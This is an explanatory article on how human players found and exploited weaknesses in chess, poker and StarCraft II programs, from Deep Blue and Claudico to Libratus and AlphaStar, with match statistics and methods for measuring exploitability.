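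In the second game Kasparov chose a passive line as Black and got a closed position, which should have suited him, but Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned. One bishop move impressed him most. He believed only the world's best players could find it, and he suggested that humans had helped the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat instead attribute the move to a deeper search. The program had been about to win material with its queen when the search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. It then spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, and found a way to keep the gain without allowing that play. Deep search had substituted for positional judgment, but it did not go deep enough to show that Kasparov could have forced a draw in the final position, which Kasparov also missed.

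Kasparov drew the next three games, one after giving up a pawn for position and another in an opening he had never played in a tournament. In the latter, Deep Blue played without a plan and he probably missed a win. In the sixth game he made a well-known opening mistake on move seven and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

Kasparov later wrote that he had relied on the conventional wisdom about anti-computer play, and that it had worked only once. That may be slightly unfair to the method, since he got promising positions in several of the drawn games, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess overall. They did, however, blame him for choosing openings in which he had little experience, a choice that can lose games if it weakens the human more than the program. Both of his losses came in lines that his old rival Anatoly Karpov liked to play as Black.

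### Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003

Before playing Deep Fritz, Kramnik went through Deep Blue's 1997 games with an ordinary version of Fritz on a laptop. In positions that required deep calculation, Fritz chose Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten, and its positional choices were usually slightly better. Kramnik had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger, and was rather frightened.

The match took place in Bahrain in October 2002. Kramnik exchanged queens early in both of his wins, which limited the tactics. *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002), from ChessBase, the company that publishes Fritz, reports that he won the third game despite coming out of the opening with an inferior position. After a draw, he lost the fifth game by blundering a piece and the sixth after sacrificing material. The match ended 4–4. It showed that a champion could outplay the program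 in quiet positions but could still lose a well-played game through one mistake.

Kasparov's match with X3D Fritz in November 2003 followed a similar course. According to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*, he got the kind of closed, manoeuvring position he wanted in the second game, but then lost because of a single blunder. The third game is probably the clearest example of a player using a closed position to beat a strong program.

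Chess players letter the columns a to h from White's left. Kasparov, as White, had pawns on the c- and d-columns facing Black's in the centre. On move six he pushed his c-pawn past Black's d-pawn instead of leaving it where Black could exchange it, which fixed the pawns on the left side of the board. Black had already moved its a-pawn one square, so it could no longer guard the third square from Black's end of the b-column, where Kasparov later put a pawn.

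On his seventh move Kasparov pushed his b-pawn two squares to support the c-pawn, and Fritz attacked it with its a-pawn. The grandmaster Mueller (2003) suggests that Fritz's reply may have been the losing move, because Kasparov then pushed the b-pawn past the a-pawn. Black's a-pawn was now weak and far from the pieces that could defend it. When Fritz offered a fight in the centre, Kasparov declined to capture and moved his queen out to attack the a-pawn. Capturing would have led to tactics, which suited Fritz.

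Black then pushed its central pawn past Kasparov's, completing the wall. On move 12, Kasparov advanced his b-pawn one more square, attacking the black queen and forcing it to retreat. His pawns now formed a diagonal chain from the centre deep into Black's side, each blocked by a black pawn. He brought a knight round to join the attack on the a-pawn.

Black's only real hope was to push its pawns on the other side of the board and attack there, but that would have taken many moves to produce anything. The Washington Times (2003) explained that the plan lay beyond what the program could calculate. The program moved a bishop forward one square to set a trap in which a careless capture would have cost Kasparov his queen. Kasparov ignored it, and the program moved the bishop back on its next turn. It had used two moves on a threat two moves deep while the danger on the left kept growing.

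Kasparov won the a-pawn and later gave a pawn back temporarily to open the a-column for his heavy pieces. Black then couldn't hold its position or stop the b-pawn, and the program's operators resigned on move 45. Luck played some part in the win. The grandmaster Joel Lautier, quoted by ChessBase, called the opening an unfortunate choice by the program. Kasparov couldn't repeat the win, and the match ended 2–2.

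### Nakamura and the fifty-move rule

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest program, in an online game in which each side had three minutes for all its moves. According to SamCopeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura closed the position and twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka's evaluation then favored its own side, but it could not break through. The program took too many risks to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and lost.

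The game lasted 271 moves, according to michechess89's *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, so Nakamura had an average of two-thirds of a second for each move. He could play that fast because most of his moves only had to keep the fortress intact. The short time limit also restricted how far ahead Rybka could search.

This was one of many games Nakamura played against programs online, and people remember it because he won. His draws in other games may be better evidence that he could repeat the method. A reader quoted by Mackenzie described watching him repeatedly give up material, block the position and draw while a piece or two behind, against a program rated 3,600 to his 3,300. A player rated 300 points lower is expected to score about 15%, so even a draw gained him rating points. But this is a spectator's account, and it doesn't include the number of games he lost.

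### Accuracy compared with results

Regan used Rybka to judge the moves in the major matches and converted each side's accuracy into a rating. These ratings offer another way to check whether humans gained from steering the game. The table below uses the Elo formula to turn the difference between the two sides' ratings into a predicted human score.

| Match | Human accuracy | Program accuracy | Predicted human score | Actual score |
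|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | 2,610 | 2,915 | 0.9 of 6 | 4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 2,585 | 2,850 | 1.1 of 6 | 2½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2,885 | 3,055 | 2.2 of 8 | 4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | 2,750 | 2,855 | 2.1 of 6 | 3 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | 2,475 | 2,955 | 0.2 of 4 | 2 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2,740 | 2,985 | 1.2 of 6 | 2 |

The humans scored 17½ points out of 36, although their accuracy predicted fewer than 8. We would expect this result if they had led the programs into positions where small inaccuracies did little harm but a lack of planning did a lot.

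The gap would also appear if the measure favoured programs, and to some extent it does. Regan warns that it really measures similarity to Rybka, another program. Its margins of error run from 140 to almost 400 points. One terrible blunder can also lower a human's accuracy for a whole match, even though it loses only one game. The humans beat the prediction even in 1997 and 2006, when they lost, so a good part of the gap probably comes from the measure.

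### What ended human wins

Programs became faster, and later ones also searched more efficiently by examining the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. By Regan's account, each extra ply had multiplied the work by about six, and this change reduced that factor to less than two. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 0.4 of a ply when the factor is six and a whole ply when it is two. Regan mentions a test in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast.

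Programmers also worked on the positions humans had been using. They added knowledge about endgames and common pawn structures, tuned the weights in their formulas with huge numbers of test games, and prepared openings that kept the position active. In the second game against Kasparov, for instance, the X3D Fritz team had chosen a line that kept the queens on the board. Stored tables gave programs perfect play once only six pieces remained, so trading down that far no longer helped humans either.

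The results changed quickly after 2003. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, 5½–½. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz 4–2 in 2006. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine*, he says a human win was still possible then but had become impossible two or three years later. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone could score 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against people.

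Programs remained weak in blocked positions after humans stopped beating them. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* still describes the failure to recognise that a locked position can be unwinnable as perhaps the computer's only weakness. But a person must first lock the position against a program that takes advantage of nearly every tactical mistake, and even then the likely result is a draw.

Grandmasters now need a handicap to have an even contest with a chess program. In August 2015 the program Komodo 9 played Petr Neuman, a grandmaster rated 2,464. Komodo started the first five games without two of its pawns and the sixth without one. The first two games were draws, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015).

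Since 2024 the handicaps have grown. Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess through self-play, has versions that play people online after starting without a knight, a rook or the queen. A grandmaster with an extra knight would expect to beat another grandmaster almost every time, yet grandmasters have lost blitz games to Leela with that advantage. Its developers adapted these versions to account for human mistakes, so here the program is the side that chooses moves to suit a particular kind of opponent. A program that assumed perfect replies would evaluate the game as lost from the start and have little basis for choosing a difficult position over an easy one.

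## Poker professionals searching for leaks over thousands of hands

Poker professionals use the word "leak" for a regular mistake that an opponent can profit from. They have trouble telling a real leak from a good run because a player who beats a program at poker may just have had better cards, whereas one who beats a program at chess has outplayed it, at least in that game.

Most of the staged matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Five shared cards then appear face up, first three together and then two one at a time, with a round of betting after each step. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a bet can be any size up to all the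 player's chips. If nobody folds, the player with the better five-card combination wins the pot. In the research version, both players start every hand with chips worth 200 big blinds.

Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a professional aims to win at least 50 mbb a hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

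### How many hands it takes

Most hands win or lose a few big blinds, but some win or lost 200. In the matches that Moravčík and colleagues ran, the swings were large enough to imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds, or 24,000 mbb, for a single hand. The standard error of a win rate, which measures how far luck typically moves it from its true value, is then

standard error = 24,000 / √(number of hands)

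The standard error is about 760 mbb after 1,000 hands and about 76 mbb after 100,000. A professional with a true advantage of 50 mbb would be losing about 47% of the time after 1,000 hands and about 25% of the time after 100,000. That advantage would reach twice the standard error after about 920,000 hands. The exact numbers depend on how aggressively the two sides play.

Short matches give almost no evidence of which player is better. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), language models played 100 hands each against the well-known poker program Slumbot. A small four-billion-parameter model won 1.5 big blinds a hand and GPT-5 lost 0.7, but the standard error over 100 hands is about 2.4 big blinds a hand, larger than either result. Even long matches can be inconclusive. A program described in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) played 900,000 hands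 against Slumbot and won an average of 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7 thousandths.

Organisers can remove some of the luck by having every hand played twice. Two teammates play in separate rooms, and the second gets the cards that the program held against the first. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which one person holds two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the program holds the aces and wins $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played better, but the two together favour the program. Some luck remains because the two tables stop matching as soon as the players bet differently.

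A statistical correction can remove much more of the luck. The method in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) relies on knowing the program's strategy, but not the human's. It averages the result over all the private cards the program might have held, then subtracts the estimated effect of each lucky or unlucky card and of each random choice by the program. These corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either side. Burch and colleagues found that the method can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

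### Where the leaks come from

The full game has more than 10^160 decision points. Programmers in the early 2010s cut this to around 10^14 in a simplified game by grouping hands and limiting bet sizes. When an opponent bets an amount that the simplified game leaves out, the program has to round it to one that the simplified game includes.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last betting round, and the simplified game allows only bets of 100 and 200. The program calls a bet of 100 half the time and a bet of 200 a third of the time, so a bluff of either size breaks even. If the program always rounds an opponent's bet to the nearest of these sizes, an opponent with an unbeatable hand can bet 149. The program treats this as 100 and calls half the time, so the bet earns 74.5 chips on average, compared with 66.7 for a bet of 200 and 50 for a bet of 100.

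The opponent bets 151 chips with a hopeless hand. The program treats the bet as 200 and folds two times in three, so the bluff gains 16 chips on average. A human would soon notice that a bet of 151 is always a bluff, but a program with a fixed strategy would keep folding.

Programmers reduced this leak by rounding at random. Ganzfried gives the formula used in the program Claudico, where x is the opponent's bet and A and B are the nearest known sizes below and above it, all as fractions of the pot:

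probability of rounding down to A = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For a bet of 150 in the example, the probability is 0.4. The program then calls half the time in 40% of cases and a third of the time in the other 60%, so it calls 40% of the time overall. A bluff of 150 wins 100 chips 60% of the time and loses 150 the other 40%, so it breaks even on average.

The formula helps less when there are more rounds to play. If the program rounds a bet of 150 down to 100 and calls, it plays the next round as if the pot were 300 chips when it is really 400. It also bases every later decision on the wrong pot size, and another odd bet can increase the error.

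### Gautam Rao against PsOpti

Professionals were looking for leaks before no-limit programs played well enough to be worth studying. PsOpti, a 2003 University of Alberta program, played hold'em with fixed bet sizes, so it didn't have to round its opponents' bets. But in each betting round after the first, it sorted all possible hands into about seven groups, making much coarser distinctions than a professional would.

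In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues report that more than 100 volunteers played their programs online. One experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match and said "the bot has me figured out now", although the program kept no record of how its opponents played.

The only world-class player was Gautam Rao, the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online poker room. He usually won by betting aggressively until his opponents folded. PsOpti kept calling, sometimes with nothing better than a queen or a jack, and after 3,700 hands Rao was behind by 200 small bets (a small bet is the lower of the game's two fixed bet sizes). He stopped to reconsider, then played less aggressively and won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands. He also knew that the program didn't adapt, so he could test it methodically without it learning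 to exploit his predictable play.

Over all 7,030 hands, Rao won an average of 0.048 small bets a hand. With a typical standard deviation of six small bets a hand, the standard error is about 0.07, so he could easily have been the weaker player. The evidence from his change of style is also inconclusive, because he credited part of the 600-bet gain to good cards and roughly broke even over the last 2,200 hands.

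Billings and colleagues thought that a master could eventually win 0.2 small bets a hand or more, but only by understanding the program's design, which is hard to learn from its play. Billings, a poker master who did understand the design, won 0.228 small bets a hand over 2,872 hands. This is about two standard errors above zero and fits the estimate, though it is one result among many short matches.

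### Claudico in 2015

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played the first no-limit match between a program and top professionals, at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les each played it for 20,000 hands, in two pairs with mirrored cards. Polk was first in the world at this form of poker in several player rankings.

The professionals won 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb a hand. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, reports that the win was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) likewise places the result at the edge of significance. Most poker professionals would consider 92 mbb a huge margin, yet 80,000 mirrored hands were barely enough to confirm that the humans were better.

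Rounding errors led to some terrible folds. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four and had bet almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before any shared cards appeared. Because it had rounded down an earlier raise, it played as if it had bet only about 7,000, and it folded when the opponent raised again. Calling would have been profitable if it won more than about 25% of the time, and it would have won about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. If it had bet only 7,000, it would have needed to win about 33% of the time, and folding would have been reasonable.

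In another hand, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the simplified game. Claudico treated the raise as a call, which its formula did only about 3% of the time. It later folded a good hand after betting about three-quarters of its chips.

After the match, Polk went through the logs of both hands with Ganzfried and agreed that the folds would have made sense with the smaller pots. He seems to have considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. The logs confirm the leak, but not how much the professionals earned from it. They couldn't make the program round in the wrong direction at will, and their 92 mbb also includes what they gained from everything else they did better.

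Polk's other main criticism, about the enormous bluffs Claudico sometimes made, has less support. In one case, the program bet about 19,000 chips to win a pot of 1,700. Such a bluff works best when the program holds a card that the opponent would need for a very strong hand, but Claudico's calculation for the last round grouped all the weakest hands together and mostly didn't account for this. The programmers agreed and removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' own analysis, the program had been profiting from those bets.

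The professionals' analysis also suggested that Claudico gained from another habit that poker books condemn, calling the big blind as its first action instead of raising or folding. These analyses used only part of the 80,000 hands, so luck could have affected them even more than it affected the match result. They are still a good reason not to assume that an odd-looking play is a leak.

### DeepStack's professional opponents in 2016

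DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, avoids rounding its opponent's bets. Before each action, it solves a new simplified game that starts from the real pot. A neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth at the point where the calculation stops.

Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack in November and December 2016 against 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each player had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three who finished. Only eleven finished. The table gives the results for four of them and the total, in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with 95% margins of error. Positive numbers mean the player won.

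| Player | Chips won or lost | After correcting for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | +515 ± 575 | −70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | +65 ± 648 | −126 ± 103 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | +87 ± 753 | −411 ± 138 |
| Phil Laak | −774 ± 677 | −212 ± 143 |
| All 33 players | −492 ± 220 | −486 ± 40 |

Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy finished with more chips than they started with, so any of them could have believed they had found a way to beat the program. After the correction, all eleven finishers were behind, ten of them by a statistically significant amount. The exception was Sturc, who may have been about as good as DeepStack, since the margin of error on his result includes zero.

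The matches were a weaker test of whether DeepStack had leaks. The players completed an average of about 1,360 hands each, and most had little financial reason to use them for experiments. Brown and Sandholm also point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the players were not specialists in the two-player game.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In January 2017, four specialists searched much harder for leaks in Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus. Les and Kim returned, joined by Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, and the four played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a share of $200,000. They pooled their notes and tried different bet sizes to find ones the program handled badly.

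From the third betting round on, Libratus calculated a new strategy that included the opponent's exact bet, to keep the opponent from gaining anything by choosing an unusual size. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach on a poker game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. A program that rounded unfamiliar bets could lose 1,465 mbb a hand to a perfect opponent, while one that recalculated could lose 119.

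In the first two rounds, Libratus still mostly used a stored strategy and rounded opponents' bets to sizes in it. There were many such sizes, but the professionals could search the gaps between them for bets that won them money. Each day, the program listed the first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that were furthest from any size in the stored strategy. It selected about three, calculated responses overnight and added those that were ready by morning. These repairs closed the gaps to all opponents because they were not tailored to the four professionals.

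Libratus changed during the match, and heavy use of a profitable bet size made a fix more likely. The professionals could have exploited a weakness for longer by using it rarely, but they would have won less and taken longer to find out whether it was real. Libratus also randomly varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% in either direction from hand to hand, so they had to keep adjusting.

Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. This is 147 mbb a hand, and the program finished ahead of each of the four players. If the professionals found leaks, they won less from them than they lost in the rest of their play.

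The result doesn't show how much the repairs helped, because there was no second match without them. It is also unclear how many of the repaired gaps had lost Libratus any chips. The program chose which gaps to repair by how often the players used a bet size and how far that size was from a known one, and players may well use a size often without profiting from it.

### What a calculation found

Around the same time, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that leading programs had much larger leaks than any professional had reported. Its method, local best response, plays against a program while looking up that program's exact strategy.

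At the start of a hand, the method treats every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely. A full deck contains 1,326 such pairs. After each of the program's actions, the method looks up how often the program takes that action with each pair and adjusts the probabilities. If the program raises half the time with two aces and a tenth of the time with two fives, a raise makes the aces five times as likely, relative to the fives, as they were before.

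The method then works out its chance of winning, w, by going through all the shared cards that could still appear. It compares its options as if nobody would bet again after its next action. A call, for example, is worth

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of the call

It also looks up how often the program would fold to a bet. It then takes the option with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero. Since it plays by the rules of poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

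Lisý and Bowling ran the method against programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested it against an experimental program that kept every combination of cards separate but allowed for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The table gives each program's losses in mbb a hand. In the last two columns, the method only checked or called in the first two rounds and chose among its options from the third onward.

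| Program | Against folding and calling only | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| All cards separate, two bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All three competition programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Their results against each other had not revealed this, since fewer than 24 mbb a hand separated the top three in the 2016 competition.

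The experimental program won when the method used only bet sizes from the program's simplified game, but lost 2,403 mbb when it had to round other sizes to the nearest one in that game. Rounding at random reduced the loss only to about 1,980 mbb. The competition programs, however, lost thousands of mbb even to pot-sized and all-in bets, which were almost certainly in their simplified games and so needed no rounding. Lisý and Bowling concluded that grouping different cards together had caused more of the damage than limiting the bet sizes.

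They didn't test Claudico, but it was built much like the programs they did test, except that it made a fresh calculation for the last round. It may well have had larger leaks from card grouping than from the rounding errors that Polk considered its biggest weakness.

The method found no leak in DeepStack and lost at least 350 mbb a hand to it. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack had no leaks, because the method can miss them. When the method was limited to the two bet sizes the experimental program knew, it lost 536 mbb a hand to that program, although a perfect opponent under the same limits would have won 90.

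### Why the professionals missed it

The professionals beat Claudico by 92 mbb a hand, while the calculation beat similar programs by more than 3,000. Much of the difference is probably because the calculation used data on how often the program would take each action with every possible hand. A person sees one action at a time, and sees the program's cards only if neither side folds.

It also takes a long time to learn a program's habits from play. Suppose that in some situation a program should fold 50% of the time but folds 60%. A player needs about 100 examples before the difference is twice the standard error. If the situation comes up once in 100 hands, this takes 10,000 hands, half of what each professional played against Claudico. The player also has to notice the situation, and loses chips on every experiment that fails.

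A player who knew about a card-grouping leak would still struggle to use it, because the right response changes with the private and shared cards. Anyone could copy one part of the calculation's plan, which was to wait until the third round before betting. This raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763 mbb. But the plan then required weighing more than a thousand possible hands before each bet, whereas DeepStack's opponents typically decided in less than ten seconds.

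Rounding leaks are easier for people to find and use because players choose their own bet sizes, can repeat the same size in many different hands, and sometimes see the program make an absurd fold as a result. This may be why the professionals focused on bet sizes in their reports, even if the larger leaks were elsewhere.

### Human play against poker programs in 2025 and 2026

Large matches between professionals and programs have become hard to organise. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that top players expect to be paid what they could earn in high-stakes games, and that a match has to last for weeks to produce a meaningful result. Researchers now mostly test new programs against older ones.

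Slumbot is still available for this purpose, and Provost and colleagues consider it open to exploits because of its limited bet sizes. Their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, calculates its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands, which is about four times what a strong professional usually wins but only a twentieth of what local best response won from the 2016 version. A program that plays close to equilibrium doesn't search for its opponent's leaks, so it can win comfortably without exploiting most of them.

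Language models are not yet superhuman at poker, but they have leaks that a person could exploit more easily. In March 2026 the best of those tested, GPT-5.3, lost 160 milli-big-blinds (mbb) a hand to GTO Wizard AI. When its opponent raised before the first shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands. An opponent who noticed this could respond to those reraises by folding almost all weaker hands.

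GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a professional could test it as methodically as Rao tested PsOpti. Provost and colleagues put its exploitability close to zero, but they base their claim that it is superhuman on its win over Slumbot rather than on matches with people. If a professional averaged 37 seconds a hand, as DeepStack's opponents did, confirming a 50 mbb advantage from winnings alone would take about 9,500 hours. Provost and colleagues say that correcting for luck reduces the number of hands needed tenfold, which would shorten the test to about 950 hours.

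## Human wins against AlphaStar in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources to pay for buildings, more workers and an army. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Both players give orders continuously rather than in turns, often to units in several places at once. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player who loses every building loses. No army is best against all others, because each type of unit does well against some types and badly against others.

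DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–0 in December 2018. The next month one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, won a live game against a new version by getting it to make the same mistake repeatedly.

### A league with its own exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind tested in the summer of 2019. Its neural network first learned to imitate people by predicting players' next actions in 971,000 recorded games. After this training alone, it ranked above 84% of human players.

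The network then improved by playing other versions of itself. In StarCraft, ordinary self-play tends to go in circles, because a program can learn to beat one strategy, move on to others, and forget how to beat the one it started with. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents, in what it called a league. In about half of a main agent's games, the league chose an opponent with probability proportional to

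weight = (1 − w)^p

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent meets the harder opponent 25 times as often, so it can't do well by piling up wins against weak opponents and ignoring a strategy that beats it.

The league also contained exploiters, agents that trained only to find weaknesses. Three main exploiters played against the three main agents, which each played one of the game's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which have different units). An exploiter could use a strategy that most other opponents would beat easily. Once it won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy for the main agents to train against. The exploiter then restarted from the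 imitation network and looked for another weakness. Six league exploiters searched in a similar way for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

This resembles measuring exploitability by training a learner against a fixed opponent, except that the main agents then learned to fix the weaknesses the learner had found. Training with exploiters seems to have helped. In a smaller experiment, with one race on one map, main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The exploiters had obvious weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors loops that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among the main agents alone.

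An exploiter could still miss strategies that a person would try. It started from ordinary human play and learned by trial and error, so it might never find a plan that people rarely used and that worked only after many coordinated steps.

### Ten wins and an argument about speed

The agents that played in December 2018 came from an earlier league. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), that league ran for 14 days, and each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft, or roughly ten million games. Some agents had the task of beating one particular competitor, so the league already used part of the exploiter idea.

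Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, lost 5–0 to AlphaStar while playing Protoss, although he specialised in Zerg. MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, lost by the same score a week later. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map.

The players faced a different agent in each game, so neither could learn an agent's weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar's biggest advantage had been his lack of information about it. When he saw it preparing many basic units early, he expected an all-out attack and defended too heavily. He didn't realise during the match that it never fully committed to an attack.

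Critics thought AlphaStar had won through speed. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390, but these averages are misleading because professionals make many clicks with no effect. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured five-second bursts instead. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or higher in every win over MaNa, and its clicks never missed.

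DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions. It pointed to a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and performed almost as well against other agents. But the two versions differed in how they saw the game, so comparing them couldn't show how much speed had mattered.

The dispute affects how to interpret a human win, because fast unit control can hide weak strategy. AlphaStar controlled basic units well enough to win battles that a human would have lost with the same army, so it gained less from learning when to build better units. Consistent with this, agents that were allowed more actions in a later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues became weaker, possibly because more of their training went into refining unit control than into learning varied strategies. A human who avoided evenly matched fights might find the rest of AlphaStar's play much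 less impressive, as chess players did when they closed the position against programs that calculated better than them.

### The game MaNa won

GamesBeat reported that MaNa played a new agent live on YouTube and Twitch on January 24, 2019. This agent used the camera, so it had detailed information about only one screen of the map at a time.

AlphaStar started well. It sent oracles, which are fast flying units, to kill MaNa's workers, then built a larger army and held three bases to his two. MaNa had copied AlphaStar in building more workers than professionals normally do, which probably made the worker losses less damaging.

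MaNa then loaded immortals, ground units with heavy weapons, into a flying transport called a warp prism and took them to AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. He picked up the immortals and flew out of sight before the army could trap them. When the army left, the transport came back, and the army turned around again.

AlphaStar could probably have stopped the transport by leaving a few units at home, since its army consisted mostly of stalkers, which can shoot at flying units. It could also have built a phoenix to chase the transport, since the phoenix comes from the same building as the oracle. Instead it kept making oracles, which can't attack flying units.

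MaNa lost very little on each trip, and AlphaStar never used its larger army to attack while it was ahead. MaNa spent the time building more immortals, which are especially good against stalkers, and upgrading his army's weapons. AlphaStar kept producing basic units without upgrades. When MaNa finally crossed the map, his army was much better suited to the fight, and he won.

### Camera, preparation or a real gap

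The camera was the most visible change from the December games. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar had lost as soon as it gave up one of its superhuman advantages. Korzekwa suspected that the camera was part of the reason for the loss, because this agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army.

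Korzekwa thought that short training time might also explain the loss. The live agent had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

But DeepMind trained the live agent against an existing league, so it may have improved more in seven days than the earlier agents did. The camera version reached a rating above 7,000 on the company's internal scale, about the estimated level of the agents that beat MaNa in December. This makes the camera and the short training less likely explanations for the loss. Either could still have contributed, because the rating came from games against other agents, which may never have tried MaNa's drops.

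MaNa was also better prepared. He had spent five weeks with his five losses to think about, and he no longer expected every early build-up of units to end in an all-out attack. The live agent was new to him, but it had trained against the league that produced the earlier agents and played like them in some ways. The December score may also have made him look weaker than he was, since a player with a 45% chance of winning each game would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty.

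The recording shows that MaNa found a threat to which AlphaStar gave the same bad response several times in one game. TLO, who also watched the recordings of the earlier games, said that the agents often pulled back much of their army to deal with a small attack. This suggests that the weakness existed before the camera was added. David Silver, who co-led the project, agreed that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness but said it was hard to tell whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or something else.

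AlphaStar probably had a real gap in its responses, which the camera may have made worse. MaNa repeated the trick, but only within one game, and nobody knows how often it would have worked in a series. Trying the same drops many times against the December agents would have helped settle the question, but DeepMind released only recordings of the games, and outside players had no access to the agents.

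### Ninety anonymous games

DeepMind next tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service. From July 2019, European players could opt in to being matched against it, but they weren't told when they were playing it. AlphaStar now played all three races and always used the camera. It also had a stricter speed limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019). TLO, by then a co-author on the project, thought its control was excellent but within human reach.

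Players soon worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* explains that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that recordings showed actions that were nearly impossible for a person. DeepMind stopped testing the half-trained version that used those accounts and spread the final version over several accounts.

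The final version played 30 games with each race, winning 61 of the 90 and losing 29. The table shows its ratings on the Battle.net scale. The last column uses the formula from Vinyals and colleagues to estimate how often a player with TLO's rating of 6,334 would beat it.

| Race | After imitation only | Final rating | Expected win rate for a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 54% |
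| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 69% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 81% |

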